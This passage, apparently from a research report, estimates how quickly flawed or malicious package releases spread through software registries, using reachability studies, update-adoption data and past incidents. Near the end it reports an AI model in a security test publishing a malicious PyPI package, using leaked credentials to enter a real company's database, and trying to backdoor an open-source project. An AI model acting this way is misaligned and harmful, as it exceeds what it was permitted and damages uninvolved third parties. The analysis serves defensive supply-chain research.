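Pu and colleagues then followed calls along longer chains of dependencies. On average, 68% of the packages that looked exposed on the dependency graph could not reach the vulnerable code. This average counts every vulnerability equally, whether its list has two packages or more than 50,000. It also seems to understate the reduction for lodash, because the paper describes starting the longer search only from direct dependents that called the vulnerable function. The paper's total of 166,554 exposed versions for lodash is well below the 396,112 direct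 dependents alone.

Packages that can reach a flaw also tend to be close to it. Dependency chains on npm had up to 32 steps, but 97% of the packages that could reach vulnerable code were within four steps of it. On Maven Central, Mir and colleagues found 94% of affected versions within three steps.

Go projects show a reduction too. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) checked 121 vulnerability reports for 12 popular Go projects and found that only 31, about a quarter, involved code the project could reach. This figure counts reports rather than packages, so it isn't directly comparable with the npm and Maven figures. Go suits this kind of check because its vulnerability database names the affected functions, which most advisories don't.

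All these reductions may be too large, because call graphs miss real calls. In tests on seven JavaScript projects, the tool built by Pu and colleagues found only 65% of the calls made between packages while the programs ran. They describe their reachable counts as a lower bound.

In *When Static Reachability Says No*, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) ran two Python programs and recorded which functions executed. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, a call graph had marked 123 functions as unreachable, but 113 of them ran. In Sublist3r, which searches for a website's subdomains, 19 of the 24 functions marked unreachable ran. The programs aren't typical, because the researchers chose ones where the automatic call graph disagreed with a handmade one. Still, a few missing calls can cause many errors. Adding four to asciinema's graph made 50 of the wrongly excluded functions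 reachable.

A flawed package can cause damage even if the project that installs it never calls its code, because the package can include an install script, a small program that runs during installation. Zimmermann and colleagues describe how npm ran these scripts with the user's permissions, for transitive dependencies as well as direct ones. If a coding agent writes an install script that deletes the wrong folder, the user loses that folder when the package is installed.

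Even when a dependent program reaches a vulnerable function in ordinary code, an attacker can exploit the flaw only if their input gets through the program's own checks and arrives in a form that triggers it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering and Detecting Exploitable Library Vulnerability from the Client*, give the example of a flaw that appears only when one value equals 1 and another equals 5, so a program that never passes on that combination is safe. Their method searches for such inputs automatically, but they tested it on 61 cases in which an attack was known to work, so the results can't show how often reachable flaws are exploitable. Pu and colleagues consider the question generally intractable for a whole registry. This last condition doesn't apply to ordinary bugs, which need no attacker.

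### From dependents to affected packages

Suppose that an AI tool adds a vulnerability to lodash's template function in one new release. The calculation below uses the lodash figures from Pu and colleagues where they exist and invented values elsewhere:

| Condition | Factor | Source of the number | Package versions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| depends directly on a vulnerable lodash release | – | measured for an earlier flaw | 396,112 |
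| accepts the new release | × 0.80 | illustrative | 316,890 |
| calls the template function | × 0.0292 | measured | 9,253 |
| can pass hostile input to it | × 0.10 | illustrative | 925 |

The 316,890 package versions in the second row are R, counting only direct dependents. This count does not measure how soon they adopt the release. The calculation assumes that the packages that accept the new release are as likely as the others to call template. It also leaves out transitive dependents and applications outside the registry, so the true total would be higher.

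If the tool put the flaw in code that runs whenever a program imports lodash, the third factor would be 0.667, the measured share of direct dependents that import it. About 211,000 package versions would then run the faulty code. If the flaw were a destructive install script instead, all 316,890 package versions would be affected, each as soon as someone installed it with the new release.

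## How soon does a new release reach the software that depends on it?

A new release reaches dependent software only when somebody installs it. How long that takes depends on the version constraints between the two, and on whether the dependent software's installs check for new versions or reuse the old ones.

### What an install picks up

Suppose an invented package called escape, which makes outside text safe to put in an email, is at version 1.4.2, and its maintainers publish 1.4.3 with a mistake in it. Software that depends on escape can receive the mistake if it specifies a patch range (~1.4.2) or a minor-version range (^1.4.2), but not if it specifies the exact version 1.4.2. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) points out that npm writes a minor-version range by default when a programmer adds a package, so programmers who don't change the default get the widest of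 the three.

A fresh install without a lockfile can install version 1.4.3 minutes after it is published, while a lockfile keeps the project on 1.4.2 until someone updates the lockfile. A study by He and colleagues found that 44.21% of the GitHub projects in its sample stored npm's lockfile with their code. Some of the others may use a different installer with its own kind of lockfile, so the share with no lockfile at all is probably below 56%.

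A lockfile also protects only the project it belongs to. When npm installs a package as a dependency, it ignores the lockfile that the package's author used. The author of a mail package could test it against escape 1.4.2 for months while new installs of the mail package get 1.4.3.

### A chain of three packages

Suppose that the dental clinic's reminder service uses a package called mail, mail uses layout, and layout uses escape. The service has no lockfile.

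In the first case, layout accepts any 1.x version of escape from 1.4.2 up. The maintainers publish escape 1.4.3 at 9:00 on Monday, and at 9:05 the clinic's server rebuilds the service. npm installs mail, then layout, then the newest escape that layout accepts. The service has the mistake five minutes after publication, although nobody has changed mail or layout. A longer chain of dependencies would add no delay if every constraint in it accepted the newest version.

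In the second case, layout requires exactly escape 1.4.2, a practice known as pinning. Every rebuild now installs 1.4.2 again. Nothing changes until layout's maintainer edits the manifest and publishes a new version of layout. If that takes 20 days, and mail accepts the new layout, the service gets escape 1.4.3 at its first rebuild after day 20. If mail pins layout as well, its maintainer has to publish too, and can't do so before day 20. Another 10 days there would make it day 30. The waits add up:

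**time to adoption = waits at pinned links + wait for the next fresh install or lockfile renewal**

If a package in the dependency chain pins the version of another, the clinic's programmer can use npm's overrides setting to force a particular version of that transitive dependency, but only if she knows the setting exists.

### How often constraints let a release through

Pinckney and colleagues measured which of these cases is normal by replaying npm's history. They placed a proxy server between npm's install program and the registry, and used release dates to hide every version that came out after a chosen date. The ordinary npm program then selected the versions it would have selected on that date. Earlier researchers had written their own imitations of npm's selection rules. The one Liu, Chen and colleagues built for their 2022 study matched npm on about 91% of the libraries they tested.

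In npm's first year, 2010, 78% of version constraints accepted any version above a given number. Programmers soon stopped doing this, probably because breaking changes kept being installed automatically. By 2022, exact versions and minor-version ranges together made up about 95% of constraints, and 87.32% of all constraints could accept at least some new releases without anyone editing a manifest.

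To see how releases moved in practice, the researchers took each package's last update before 2021 and picked up to 50 dependents at random, direct or transitive, that had been up to date just before it. They resolved each dependent's packages immediately after the update and then at one-day steps until the old version was gone. This gave 888,294 pairs of an update and a dependent:

| What happened | Share of pairs |
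|---|---|
| the next fresh install got the update, with no action by anyone downstream | 90.09% |
| the dependent's own developer had to act first | 9.01% |
| a developer in the middle of the chain had to act first | 0.60% |
| the dependent dropped the package | 0.29% |

Bug-fix releases passed automatically in 95.42% of cases and minor releases in 86.55%. Chains with a single pinned link in the middle are therefore rare on npm. When constraints blocked an update, 91.74% of the blocks were gone within a day. Including the automatic cases, about 99% of the pairs got the release within a day.

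The 90.09% figure means that in nine out of ten sampled pairs, a person who freshly installed the dependent right after the release would have received the new release. It doesn't measure how many dependents had actually installed it, because the resolver simulates installs and ignores lockfiles on real machines. The figure appears alongside security patches in the paper's abstract, but only 0.36% of the pairs involved a release that fixed a vulnerability, and 0.02%, or roughly 180, involved one that introduced a vulnerability.

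The sample also favors dependents that update quickly, because they all had the latest version just before the update, which neglected packages usually don't. The blocked updates cleared so fast largely because the same people often maintain both packages and update them together, so a dependent with different maintainers would probably wait longer. None of the four outcomes covers a dependent that never took the update.

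Across npm as a whole, packages are much less current. Pinckney and colleagues checked the latest version of 696,419 packages and found that only 17% had fully up-to-date dependencies on the day of release, and most of those had very few dependencies. Among the rest, half had dependencies that were on average at least 174 days out of date. *How Quickly Do Development Teams Update Their Vulnerable Dependencies?* (2024) compared npm, PyPI and Rust's Cargo, and found that dependencies were out of date for the shortest average time on PyPI. A review of such research, *Technical Lag as Latent Technical Debt* (2026), reports that dependencies on npm and Maven tend to fall further out of date over time.

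### Flaws and repairs travel the same way

npm selects updates only by version number, so a version range that accepts a repair within minutes accepts a new flaw just as fast. The maintainers' choice to label a release as major or as a bug fix can still affect whether it is installed automatically. Pinckney and colleagues found that almost all security repairs went out as bug-fix releases, while in most packages with a known vulnerability, the flaw first appeared in a major release, which both common kinds of range exclude. Only 29 packages had a vulnerability that first appeared in a bug-fix release.

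Many known vulnerabilities therefore spread more slowly at first than their fixes did. A mistake that a coding assistant made while fixing a small bug wouldn't be delayed in this way, because maintainers would normally publish the change as a bug fix. On npm, 81% of all updates carry that label. Attackers often use it too, to avoid the same delay.

### Pinning, and registries where it is common

Programmers on npm have pinned dependencies more often since about 2020, which He and colleagues link to worry about malicious releases. The 90% figure is based on updates from before 2021, so it may be somewhat high for npm today.

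Pinning has a limited effect, though, because a project controls only its direct dependencies. He and colleagues took 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other GitHub projects, changed every direct constraint to an exact version, and had npm resolve the original and pinned forms at five dates over a year. The average number of automatic updates fell only from 30.3 to 24.9. In projects with about 500 or more dependencies, pinning even increased the number of constraints that allowed new releases. npm normally tries to share one copy of a package among everything that depends on it, but pinning forces it to install several versions, each with its own dependencies.

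Pinning could matter more if the right packages did it. In a simulation, the same researchers had 100 strategically chosen npm packages pin their dependencies and review each update before accepting it. This reduced the average reach of a malicious release by about 30%. If those packages could also have passed their pinned versions on to their dependents, which npm doesn't allow, the reduction would have been 76%. Both figures hold only if the reviewers recognize every bad release, and a subtle coding mistake would be harder to spot than malware.

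Java projects that use Maven pin dependency versions extensively. In *Dependency Versioning in the Wild*, Dietrich, Pearce and colleagues call a plain version number in a Maven manifest a soft constraint. Maven may replace that version to settle a conflict between packages, but it doesn't look for the newest one, so a new release normally isn't used until someone writes its number into a manifest.

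Dates from Maven show how long that takes. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* timed 1,677 updates from the release to the day a dependent project adopted it, and grouped them by how the project was using Dependabot at the time:

| Dependabot in the project | Updates | Median delay | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no sign of it | 993 | 110.6 days | 28% | 47% |
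| security updates only | 542 | 73.2 days | 36% | 53% |
| updates to any new version | 142 | 10.4 days | 58% | 69% |
| all | 1,677 | 85.6 days | 33% | 51% |

All of these releases fixed a security vulnerability, but most projects seem to have treated them as ordinary updates. In a sample of 171 linked pull requests and issues, only 7% mentioned the vulnerability. The delays are therefore a reasonable guide to how soon projects adopt ordinary releases. A major limitation is that the study could time only projects that updated. Including those that never did would lower every percentage in the table.

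### Update bots

Much of the wait in the Maven data came before anyone proposed the update. In one of the two most common patterns, someone opened a pull request or issue a median of 105 days after the vulnerability became public, and the change followed a median of 0 days later. In the other, the medians were 57.5 and 6 days. Updates were faster when a bot opened the request, with a median delay from release to adoption of 9 days, compared with 89 days when a developer opened it. Teams that set up a bot may also care more about staying current, so the bot may not explain the whole difference.

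Once a bot proposes an update, people tend to decide quickly. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022) examined 540,665 Dependabot pull requests in 1,823 projects. Developers merged 70% of the ordinary ones, half of those within about four hours. Two scientific software communities show similar speeds in more recent studies:

- In Galaxy, a platform for analyzing research data, developers merged 69% of Dependabot's pull requests, with a median time of about eight hours, according to *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026).
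- In nf-core, a collection of shared analysis pipelines, they merged 72% of Dependabot's, with a median of about 13 hours, and 98% of those from a rival bot, Renovate, with a median of about 10 hours. These figures come from *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026).

An unmerged pull request doesn't always mean that the project refused the update. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* examined ten closed requests and found that Dependabot itself had closed nine of them, because a newer version had come out or a developer had already updated by hand.

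Some projects merge updates without any human involvement. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that automatic tools merged 8.17% of Dependabot's pull requests. One developer in the 2022 survey said nearly all of the bot's updates were merged automatically once the tests passed. Tests catch an update that breaks the project, but they may well miss a security hole that leaves everything working.

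The bot also has to detect the release. In 2022, 56% of Dependabot configurations were set to check daily and 7% monthly. If the bot checks daily and the project merges the update within hours, the project could have a release about a day after publication, although GitHub's default three-day cooldown now lengthens the delay.

Fast projects of this kind are a minority. Of the 9,165 popular GitHub repositories that Tanaka and colleagues checked in 2026, 1,529, or about 17%, had a Dependabot configuration file, which the bot needs to propose ordinary updates. Some of the others use Renovate or have no dependencies to update. In the 2022 study, 206 of the 1,823 projects had removed the bot. Among the few reasons they recorded, the most common was too many notifications.

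### Software in use

The registry figures cover packages that other programmers can download. A finished application, such as the clinic's service, is usually private, so researchers can't read its lockfile and have far fewer measurements of how soon such applications adopt a new release. After an application adopts one, its users get the updated version only when the team puts it online.

Websites are a partial exception, because they send JavaScript to every visitor's browser. The code usually arrives as a bundle, one compressed file made from many packages. Swierzy, Ohm and Meier (*Insecure Ingredients?*, 2025) identified the package versions inside bundles by comparing the code's structure with known releases, a method borrowed from plagiarism detection. In tests on real bundles, the method found the exact version 82% of the time. They then scanned 100,000 popular websites daily for six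 weeks from November 2024.

During six weeks of scans, a little over 18% of the sites with suitable bundles updated to a version that was at most 16 weeks old. No more than 15% of sites moved to a version less than four weeks old. The real shares are probably higher, because a site that updates every few months could easily have done so outside the six weeks. A few large suppliers also affect the results. Two add-ons for Shopify, which provides online shops, produced over 40% of the updates in one category. The scans can't detect what runs on a website's own servers.

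Some sites load a package straight from a public server instead of installing it, and the address can point to the latest version rather than a particular one. Swierzy and colleagues found that about half of the addresses for two popular services, jsDelivr and unpkg, did this. On those sites, a flawed release can reach visitors without the site's owner building or changing anything.

Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2026) covers server software, using data from tens of thousands of applications that belong to the monitoring company's customers. Half of the organizations had used at least one library version within a day of its release, though an organization with thousands of dependencies counts toward that half even if only one of them updates that quickly. The median dependency was 278 days behind the latest major version, up from 215 the year before, and in Java it was 492 days behind.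 Dependencies were a median of 172 days behind in services deployed daily, compared with 295 days in those deployed less than once a month.

### Estimating F(t)

F(t), the share of eligible dependents that have taken a release by time t, is an average over projects with very different habits. The table below divides npm projects into three groups. It assumes that projects with a lockfile are as likely as others to use Dependabot, and it borrows two of the 30-day figures from Maven. The figures marked with an asterisk are invented:

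| Group | Share of projects | Updated after 7 days | Updated after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| no lockfile | 56% | 50%* | 90%* |
| lockfile and update bot | 7% | 40%* | 58% |
| lockfile, no bot | 37% | 10%* | 28% |
| all | 100% | 35% | 65% |

For the first week, the sum is F(7 days) = 0.56 × 0.50 + 0.07 × 0.40 + 0.37 × 0.10 = 0.345, or about 35%. Projects without a lockfile account for about four fifths of it. If only 10% of them did a fresh install in the first week, rather than 50%, F(7 days) would be 12%. Doubling the number of projects with a bot would raise the 35% by only about two points. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how often projects without a lockfile install their packages afresh, which public manifests don't record.

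## How fast did past faulty and malicious releases spread?

Past incidents give some evidence of how often projects do a fresh install of their packages, because if a bad release is available for only a few hours, nearly everyone who has it must have installed it in that time.

| Incident | Kind of fault | Time available | Measured reach | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left-pad (March 2016) | author removed a package that others needed | 2.5 hours | hundreds of failures a minute | installs failed |
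| is-promise (April 2020) | mistake in a package's settings | about 3 hours | not measured; about 3.5 million GitHub projects used the package | builds failed |
| Log4Shell (2013–2021) | vulnerability | about 8 years | about 17,000 Java packages | a researcher found it |
| CrowdStrike (July 2024) | faulty data file in an automatic update | 78 minutes | 8.5 million Windows devices | computers crashed |
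| tj-actions (March 2025) | malicious code in a shared build step | about a day | not measured here; more than 23,000 repositories used the step | a monitoring tool saw odd network traffic |
| debug and chalk (September 2025) | malicious releases | about 2 hours | at least 10% of the cloud environments one company sees | a company that scans new releases |
| Shai-Hulud (September 2025) | self-spreading malicious releases | several days | more than 500 packages | a developer |
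| axios (March 2026) | malicious releases | about 3 hours | at least 135 computers among one company's customers | an automated scanner, then users |
| Claude Mythos 5's package (2026) | malicious package published by an AI model | about 1 hour | 15 systems | the registry's security systems |

For left-pad, the time is how long the package was missing. The reach figures count very different things, so they don't rank the incidents.

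### Honest mistakes

The is-promise incident is probably the closest match to a mistake by a coding assistant. The package's two lines of code check whether a JavaScript object is a promise, a placeholder for a result that isn't ready yet. On Saturday, April 25, 2020, its maintainer, Forbes Lindesay, published version 2.2.0 to support a newer way of loading code. He got one setting in package.json wrong, so recent versions of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, could not load the package. Snyk, a security company, notes in *Why did is-promise happen and what can we learn from it* (2020) that a change of this kind should go out as a breaking release. Lindesay had labeled it a minor one, so version ranges that allow minor updates accepted it.

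Builds started failing as soon as the new version of is-promise was released, according to *Another one-line npm package breaks the JavaScript ecosystem*, and the broken tools included some from Facebook, Google and Amazon. In a GitHub discussion titled *ERR_INVALID_PACKAGE_TARGET*, one user traced the failure to run-async, which accepted is-promise ^2.1.0 and so allowed the new version. The first attempted fix, version 2.2.1, didn't work. Lindesay published a working fix, version 2.2.2, about three hours after the faulty release.

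Only a few hundred packages depended directly on is-promise (about 500 by Snyk's count and 766 by the news article's), but GitHub listed around 3.5 million projects that used it. Most of those projects can't have installed the bad version in three hours. The package had 12 million downloads a week, or about 214,000 in an average three-hour period, and many of those would have been older versions pinned by lockfiles.

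Snyk found that the release mostly affected people creating new projects. When a programmer uses npm's npx command to run a tool such as create-react-app, which sets up a new web project, npm installs the tool's dependencies afresh. The tool author's lockfile doesn't help, because npm ignores it. Software that was already running kept working, although some developers couldn't build new versions of it.

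The left-pad incident involved a missing package rather than a faulty one. Azer Koçulu, a JavaScript developer, withdrew 273 packages from npm without warning after losing a dispute over the name of another of his packages. One of the 273 was left-pad, 17 lines of code that many developers used without knowing it. Shortly after 2:30 p.m. Pacific time on March 22, 2016, npm's staff began to see hundreds of failures a minute, as projects that depended on left-pad, directly or through other packages, tried to download it.

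Another developer published an identical replacement within ten minutes, but he had to number it 1.0.0 because npm doesn't let a new owner reuse old version numbers. Many installs kept failing because they reached left-pad through a package called line-numbers, which required exactly version 0.0.3. An exact version requirement would have protected a project from the is-promise mistake, but here it blocked the replacement. npm finally restored version 0.0.3 from a backup, ending a disruption that had lasted two and a half hours.

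Both incidents reached people only when they installed something. CrowdStrike, a security company, instead sent its faulty update directly to its customers' computers. Its product, Falcon, watches for signs of attack and regularly receives new data files that describe what to look for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company sent a file with bad contents at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024. The program that checks such files had a bug and passed it, and the company had confidence in the file because earlier ones of the same type had worked. When Falcon read the file, Windows crashed.

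CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. That comes to an average of about 109,000 devices a minute. Computers that weren't online during those 78 minutes were not affected.

Customers could choose to run Falcon one or two versions behind the latest, but this setting applied only to the program, not to the data files. CrowdStrike also released new versions of the program in stages, starting with its own computers. It did not promise to do the same for data files until after the incident. Recovery took far longer than the spread. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of the Windows installations were back online on July 29, ten days after the incident.

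Packages rarely spread like this, because a registry sends out a package only when someone requests it. The nearest equivalent is a website that loads the latest version of a package from a public server each time someone visits. For most other software, 109,000 machines a minute is too fast to be a useful guide to how quickly an AI coding error would spread.

### Loud and quiet faults

The is-promise, left-pad and CrowdStrike faults stopped software from working, so people noticed at once. A similar fault more recently affected Buffer, which makes a tool for scheduling social media posts. Buffer's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an upgraded dependency made its web app crash on startup, leaving users with a blank page. The company reversed the upgrade, and the outage lasted about 26 minutes.

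A quiet fault leaves the software working. The usual example is Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, a Java package that programs use to record what they are doing. An attacker could send a server specially written text, and if the program logged it, Log4j could fetch and run the attacker's code. The feature responsible had been in Log4j since 2013. Its developers first heard of the danger in late November 2021 from a researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba, CBS News reported.

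By then Log4j was in millions of systems, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated the case. About 17,000 packages on Maven Central, or 4% of the registry, depended on log4j-core, the package with the flaw, according to a revised count covered by Cybersecurity Dive. Many people still quote an earlier count from Google (2021) of 35,863 packages, or more than 8%. That number is too high because it included dependents of log4j-api, a companion package that turned out not to have the flaw.

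Most of the packages in Google's original count got Log4j through other packages. It was more than one level down in over 80% of them and five levels down in the majority, according to the passage quoted in Corbet's *Understanding the Impact of Apache Log4j Vulnerability (Google)* (2021). Because pinning is common in Java, a new release is often delayed at each level. Over eight years, those delays hardly limited the flaw's spread. A flaw that nobody is looking for can spread very slowly and still reach nearly everything that uses the package. The Cyber Safety Review Board expects vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer, according to The Record's *First Cyber Safety Review Board report*.

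How far a fault can spread therefore depends on how long it goes unnoticed and how fast dependents update. In the earlier estimate for npm, F(t) was 35% after a week and 65% after a month. An obvious fault that the maintainers fix in three hours reaches only the small share of dependents that update in that time, while one that goes unnoticed for long enough can reach nearly all the dependents that eventually update.

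AI coding tools make both mistakes that stop a program and mistakes that let it keep running. A JavaScript or Python program normally stops when it reaches an undefined variable, but it usually keeps running when a file path is unsafe. Even a mistake that would stop the program can go unnoticed for a while if the faulty line seldom runs, for example because it handles a rare error.

### Attacks on popular packages

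Malicious releases are usually designed to go unnoticed, at least for the first few hours, and security companies have timed several of them closely. They spread through the same version constraints and installs as accidental errors, so they give some idea of how quickly the fastest dependent projects update.

In March 2025 an attacker put malicious code into tj-actions/changed-files, a ready-made build step that lists the files a change has touched. More than 23,000 GitHub repositories used it. Projects usually refer to such a step by a tag, a label such as "v45" that points to one version of the code and that the step's owner can move to another. The attacker moved the existing tags to the malicious version, so projects that had used the same tag for months ran the malicious code at their next build. It printed passwords and keys into the build's log. This wouldn't work on npm, where nobody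 can replace the contents of a published version, so an exact version number there protects a project much better than a tag does on GitHub.

The attack on debug and chalk in September 2025 began with a phishing email that led their maintainer, a developer known as Qix, to a fake npm login page. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the attacker used his account to publish malicious versions of at least 18 packages, including debug and chalk, which colors text in a terminal. Palo Alto Networks' *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack Puts Billions of Weekly Downloads at Risk* (2025) puts the affected packages' combined downloads at more than 2.6 billion a week.

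The malicious code ran in the browsers of people who visited an affected website and changed the recipient of any cryptocurrency payment they made. It did nothing harmful on servers. Aikido, a Belgian company that scans new releases, spotted the code, and within about two hours of the first release the maintainer had begun removing the bad versions. The attackers seem to have stolen very little. Many companies received the code, but only some of them put it on a website, and fewer had visitors who were paying in cryptocurrency at the time.

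Later that month, a worm called Shai-Hulud appeared. A worm is malicious code that copies itself without further help from the attacker. When a developer installed an infected package, the code searched the computer for npm access tokens, which work in place of a password. If it found one, it published infected versions of the packages that the developer was allowed to update. *Shai-Hulud malware attack*, an early discussion, gives a count of more than 40 packages in its headline. The total later passed 500. Related attacks continued into 2026. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, reports a June 1 attack that compromised at least 32 packages published under a Red Hat name.

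A worm's spread doesn't follow N(t) = R × F(t), because R, the number of projects that could ever receive the bad code, grows as the worm spreads. Each infected maintainer adds a new set of packages and all their dependents. An ordinary coding mistake can't infect maintainers, so its R is more or less fixed on the day of release.

### Axios, minute by minute

The attack with the best timing data is the one on axios, a JavaScript package for sending requests over the web. Axios has about 100 million downloads a week, and Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) counts 174,000 npm packages that depend on it. The attacker spent about two weeks deceiving the lead maintainer. He posed as the founder of a real company, invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace and then to a video meeting, and got him to install what looked like a missing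 piece of software. The software gave the attacker control of the maintainer's computer and, through it, his npm account.

The attacker left the code of axios alone and added a new dependency called plain-crypto-js, which ran an install script that took over the computer. Huntress, a security company that monitors its customers' computers, published this sequence for March 30 and 31, 2026:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
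|---|---|
| 23:59:12 | attacker publishes the malicious version of plain-crypto-js |
| 00:05:41 | an automated scanner at the security company Socket flags it as malware |
| 00:21:58 | attacker publishes axios 1.14.1, which depends on it |
| 00:23:27 | first infection that Huntress saw, on a Mac |
| 00:58:05 | first infection that Huntress saw on Windows |
| 01:00:57 | attacker publishes axios 0.30.4, for projects on the older series |
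| about 03:30 | npm removes both axios releases |

The first infection came 89 seconds after the release. Huntress attributes this speed to automated builds and developers' machines that accepted any newer 1.x version and had no lockfile in effect. At least 135 of its customers' computers contacted the attacker's server. On one of them, the malicious package was inside a set of tools for WordPress, so the computer's owner may not have known about axios.

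The scanner had flagged plain-crypto-js 16 minutes before axios began to depend on it, but the axios release still stayed up for about three hours. Users reported the problem on GitHub around 01:00, but the attacker also controlled the maintainer's account there and deleted their reports. Another member of the project warned the community and contacted npm. According to the maintainer's timeline, quoted in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), npm removed the releases at 03:15, slightly earlier than Huntress reports.

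Nobody can convert Huntress's count of 135 computers into a share of all axios users without knowing how many of its customers' computers install JavaScript packages. Someone has tried to measure a share for debug and chalk.

### From two hours to a day

Wiz, which scans its customers' cloud systems for security problems, looked for the debug and chalk releases in the environments it can see. An environment is roughly one customer's rented servers and the software on them. Wiz's *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack* (2025) reports that 99% of environments contained at least one of the targeted packages before the attack, and that at least 10% contained the malicious code afterward, in files built for websites. Wiz concludes that the code spread this far in the two hours it was available.

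These data come from one vendor, Wiz, whose customers are organizations that use cloud services and pay for security. Wiz didn't publish how many environments it had checked. Even so, this is one of the few measurements of F(t) during the first hours of a release.

The simplest way is to assume a constant rate: in every hour, each environment that doesn't yet have the release has the same chance of getting it. If the rate is λ per hour, then

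**share reached after t hours = 1 − e^(−λt)**

A share of 10% after two hours means that e^(−2λ) = 0.9, so λ = −ln 0.9 / 2 = 0.053 per hour. After 24 hours the share would be 1 − e^(−0.053 × 24), or about 72%.

The formula probably overstates how far the code would have spread if nobody had noticed the attack. It gives nearly three quarters of these environments by the next day and more than 99.9% after a week, and the second figure is hard to reconcile with the long update delays in Datadog's data on server software.

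The main problem is that environments differ. Those that rebuild their software many times a day take a new release first, and once they have it, the ones left over are slower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only a fifth of environments could get the release this week and that half of those got it in the first two hours. The other four fifths have lockfiles that nobody will renew for a while. The two assumptions agree at two hours and then separate quickly:

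| Hours after release | Same rate for all | One fifth fast, the rest not updating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 27% | 17.5% |
| 24 | 72% | 20% |

Wiz's measurement fits both columns equally well. Telling them apart would require a second measurement later in the day, but the attack was over by then.

An environment is also much larger than a project, and it counts as reached if even one build in it picked up the malicious code. Suppose that each environment has 50 projects, all equally likely to take the release and independent of each other. If 10% of environments have at least one affected project after two hours, each project's chance of being affected is only 1 − 0.9^(1/50), or about 0.2%. At a constant rate, about 72% of environments but only 2.5% of projects would have the release after a day. The figure of 50 is invented, but any large organization has many projects, so the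 share of projects affected must be well below the share of environments.

Several details of the attack also pushed the two-hour figure up. The attacker released bad versions of at least 18 very popular packages together, so a build that missed one could easily pick up another. A flaw in only one package would have had fewer ways to reach a build. The attack also took place on a Monday between 13:16 and about 15:15 UTC, afternoon in Europe and morning on the US East Coast. Many developers are at work during those hours, so the rate measured then won't continue overnight.

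The length of the window is uncertain too. Wiz's two-hour window ends at about the time the maintainer began his cleanup, but some bad versions may have stayed on npm longer. If the true window was four hours, the constant-rate estimate for a day falls from 72% to 47%. Wiz also wrote "at least 10%", so its searches may have missed some copies, which would raise the estimate.

Axios gives a partial check, because the same company measured it six months later. Wiz's *Axios NPM Distribution Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found axios in about 80% of environments and saw the malicious code run in 3% of the affected ones. Over a window of about three hours, that is a rate of −ln 0.97 / 3 = 0.010 per hour. At that rate, the code would run in about 22% of affected environments within a day.

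The two results measure different things. For axios, Wiz counted environments where the malware ran, and the malware deleted its own installation files afterwards. For debug and chalk, Wiz counted environments where the code was present. The axios releases also came out just after midnight UTC, when most European offices were closed. But a method that gives 72% for one attack and 22% for another is too sensitive to circumstances to use for forecasting. It is safer to conclude only that, for very popular npm packages, between a few percent and a tenth of the organizations that one company monitors took in a bad release within two or three hours.

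### A malicious package from an AI model

Claude Mythos 5's malicious package came from the misconfigured security test mentioned earlier, in which the model had to break into a fictional company. The model found instructions for the company's employees to install a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI. It decided to register the name and wait for the company's computers to install its code.

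Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a package an AI model published on PyPI was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. In a later assessment, Anthropic added that the model had published three versions and that 15 systems had installed the package. It said these systems probably all belonged to security companies, which routinely install new packages in isolation to test them. The isolation failed at one company, where a scanner exposed its login details while installing the package, and the model used them to get into the company's database.

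As far as anyone knows, no ordinary project installed the package. It was new and no existing software depended on it, so R was close to zero. The company that was supposed to install it existed only in the exercise. The axios release reached computers all over the world within an hour because thousands of projects were already set to accept the next version. A package that an AI tool has just created doesn't spread until somebody chooses it, unless other tools or documents already recommend its name.

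The 15 installs also show how many downloads a package can get without having any users. Scanners fetch new releases within minutes, and download counts include these downloads. Scanner downloads barely change the total for a package with millions of downloads, but a small package's early downloads could come almost entirely from scanners.

In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 also tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but the maintainer rejected the change (The Hacker News, *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing*, 2026).

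### What incidents can't show

The record includes only cases that somebody noticed. It probably overrepresents obvious faults, as well as malware, which security companies specifically look for. Subtle mistakes are much more likely to be missing. For example, a list like the one above would not have included Log4Shell before November 2021, although the flaw had been spreading for eight years.

Such cases can easily go unnoticed. Anthropic found the PyPI incident only in July 2026, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem. Anthropic's models had broken into systems at three organizations, and the two it could initially reach hadn't noticed. The review missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic identified in August.

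Attacks are also a biased sample because attackers target packages with millions of downloads, while an AI tool can make a mistake in any package it works on. Most packages have few dependents, so a typical mistake could spread to far fewer projects than the axios malware could.

Attackers also want speed, since they expect to lose access within hours. They pick version numbers that common constraints accept, and the axios attacker published on both the current and the older series to reach more projects. The harmful code ran at installation, so the attacker didn't have to wait for anyone to start the program. A maintainer who merges an AI tool's faulty change isn't trying to spread it quickly, so the change might go out in a major release that most constraints exclude, or sit in the main codebase for weeks before the next release.

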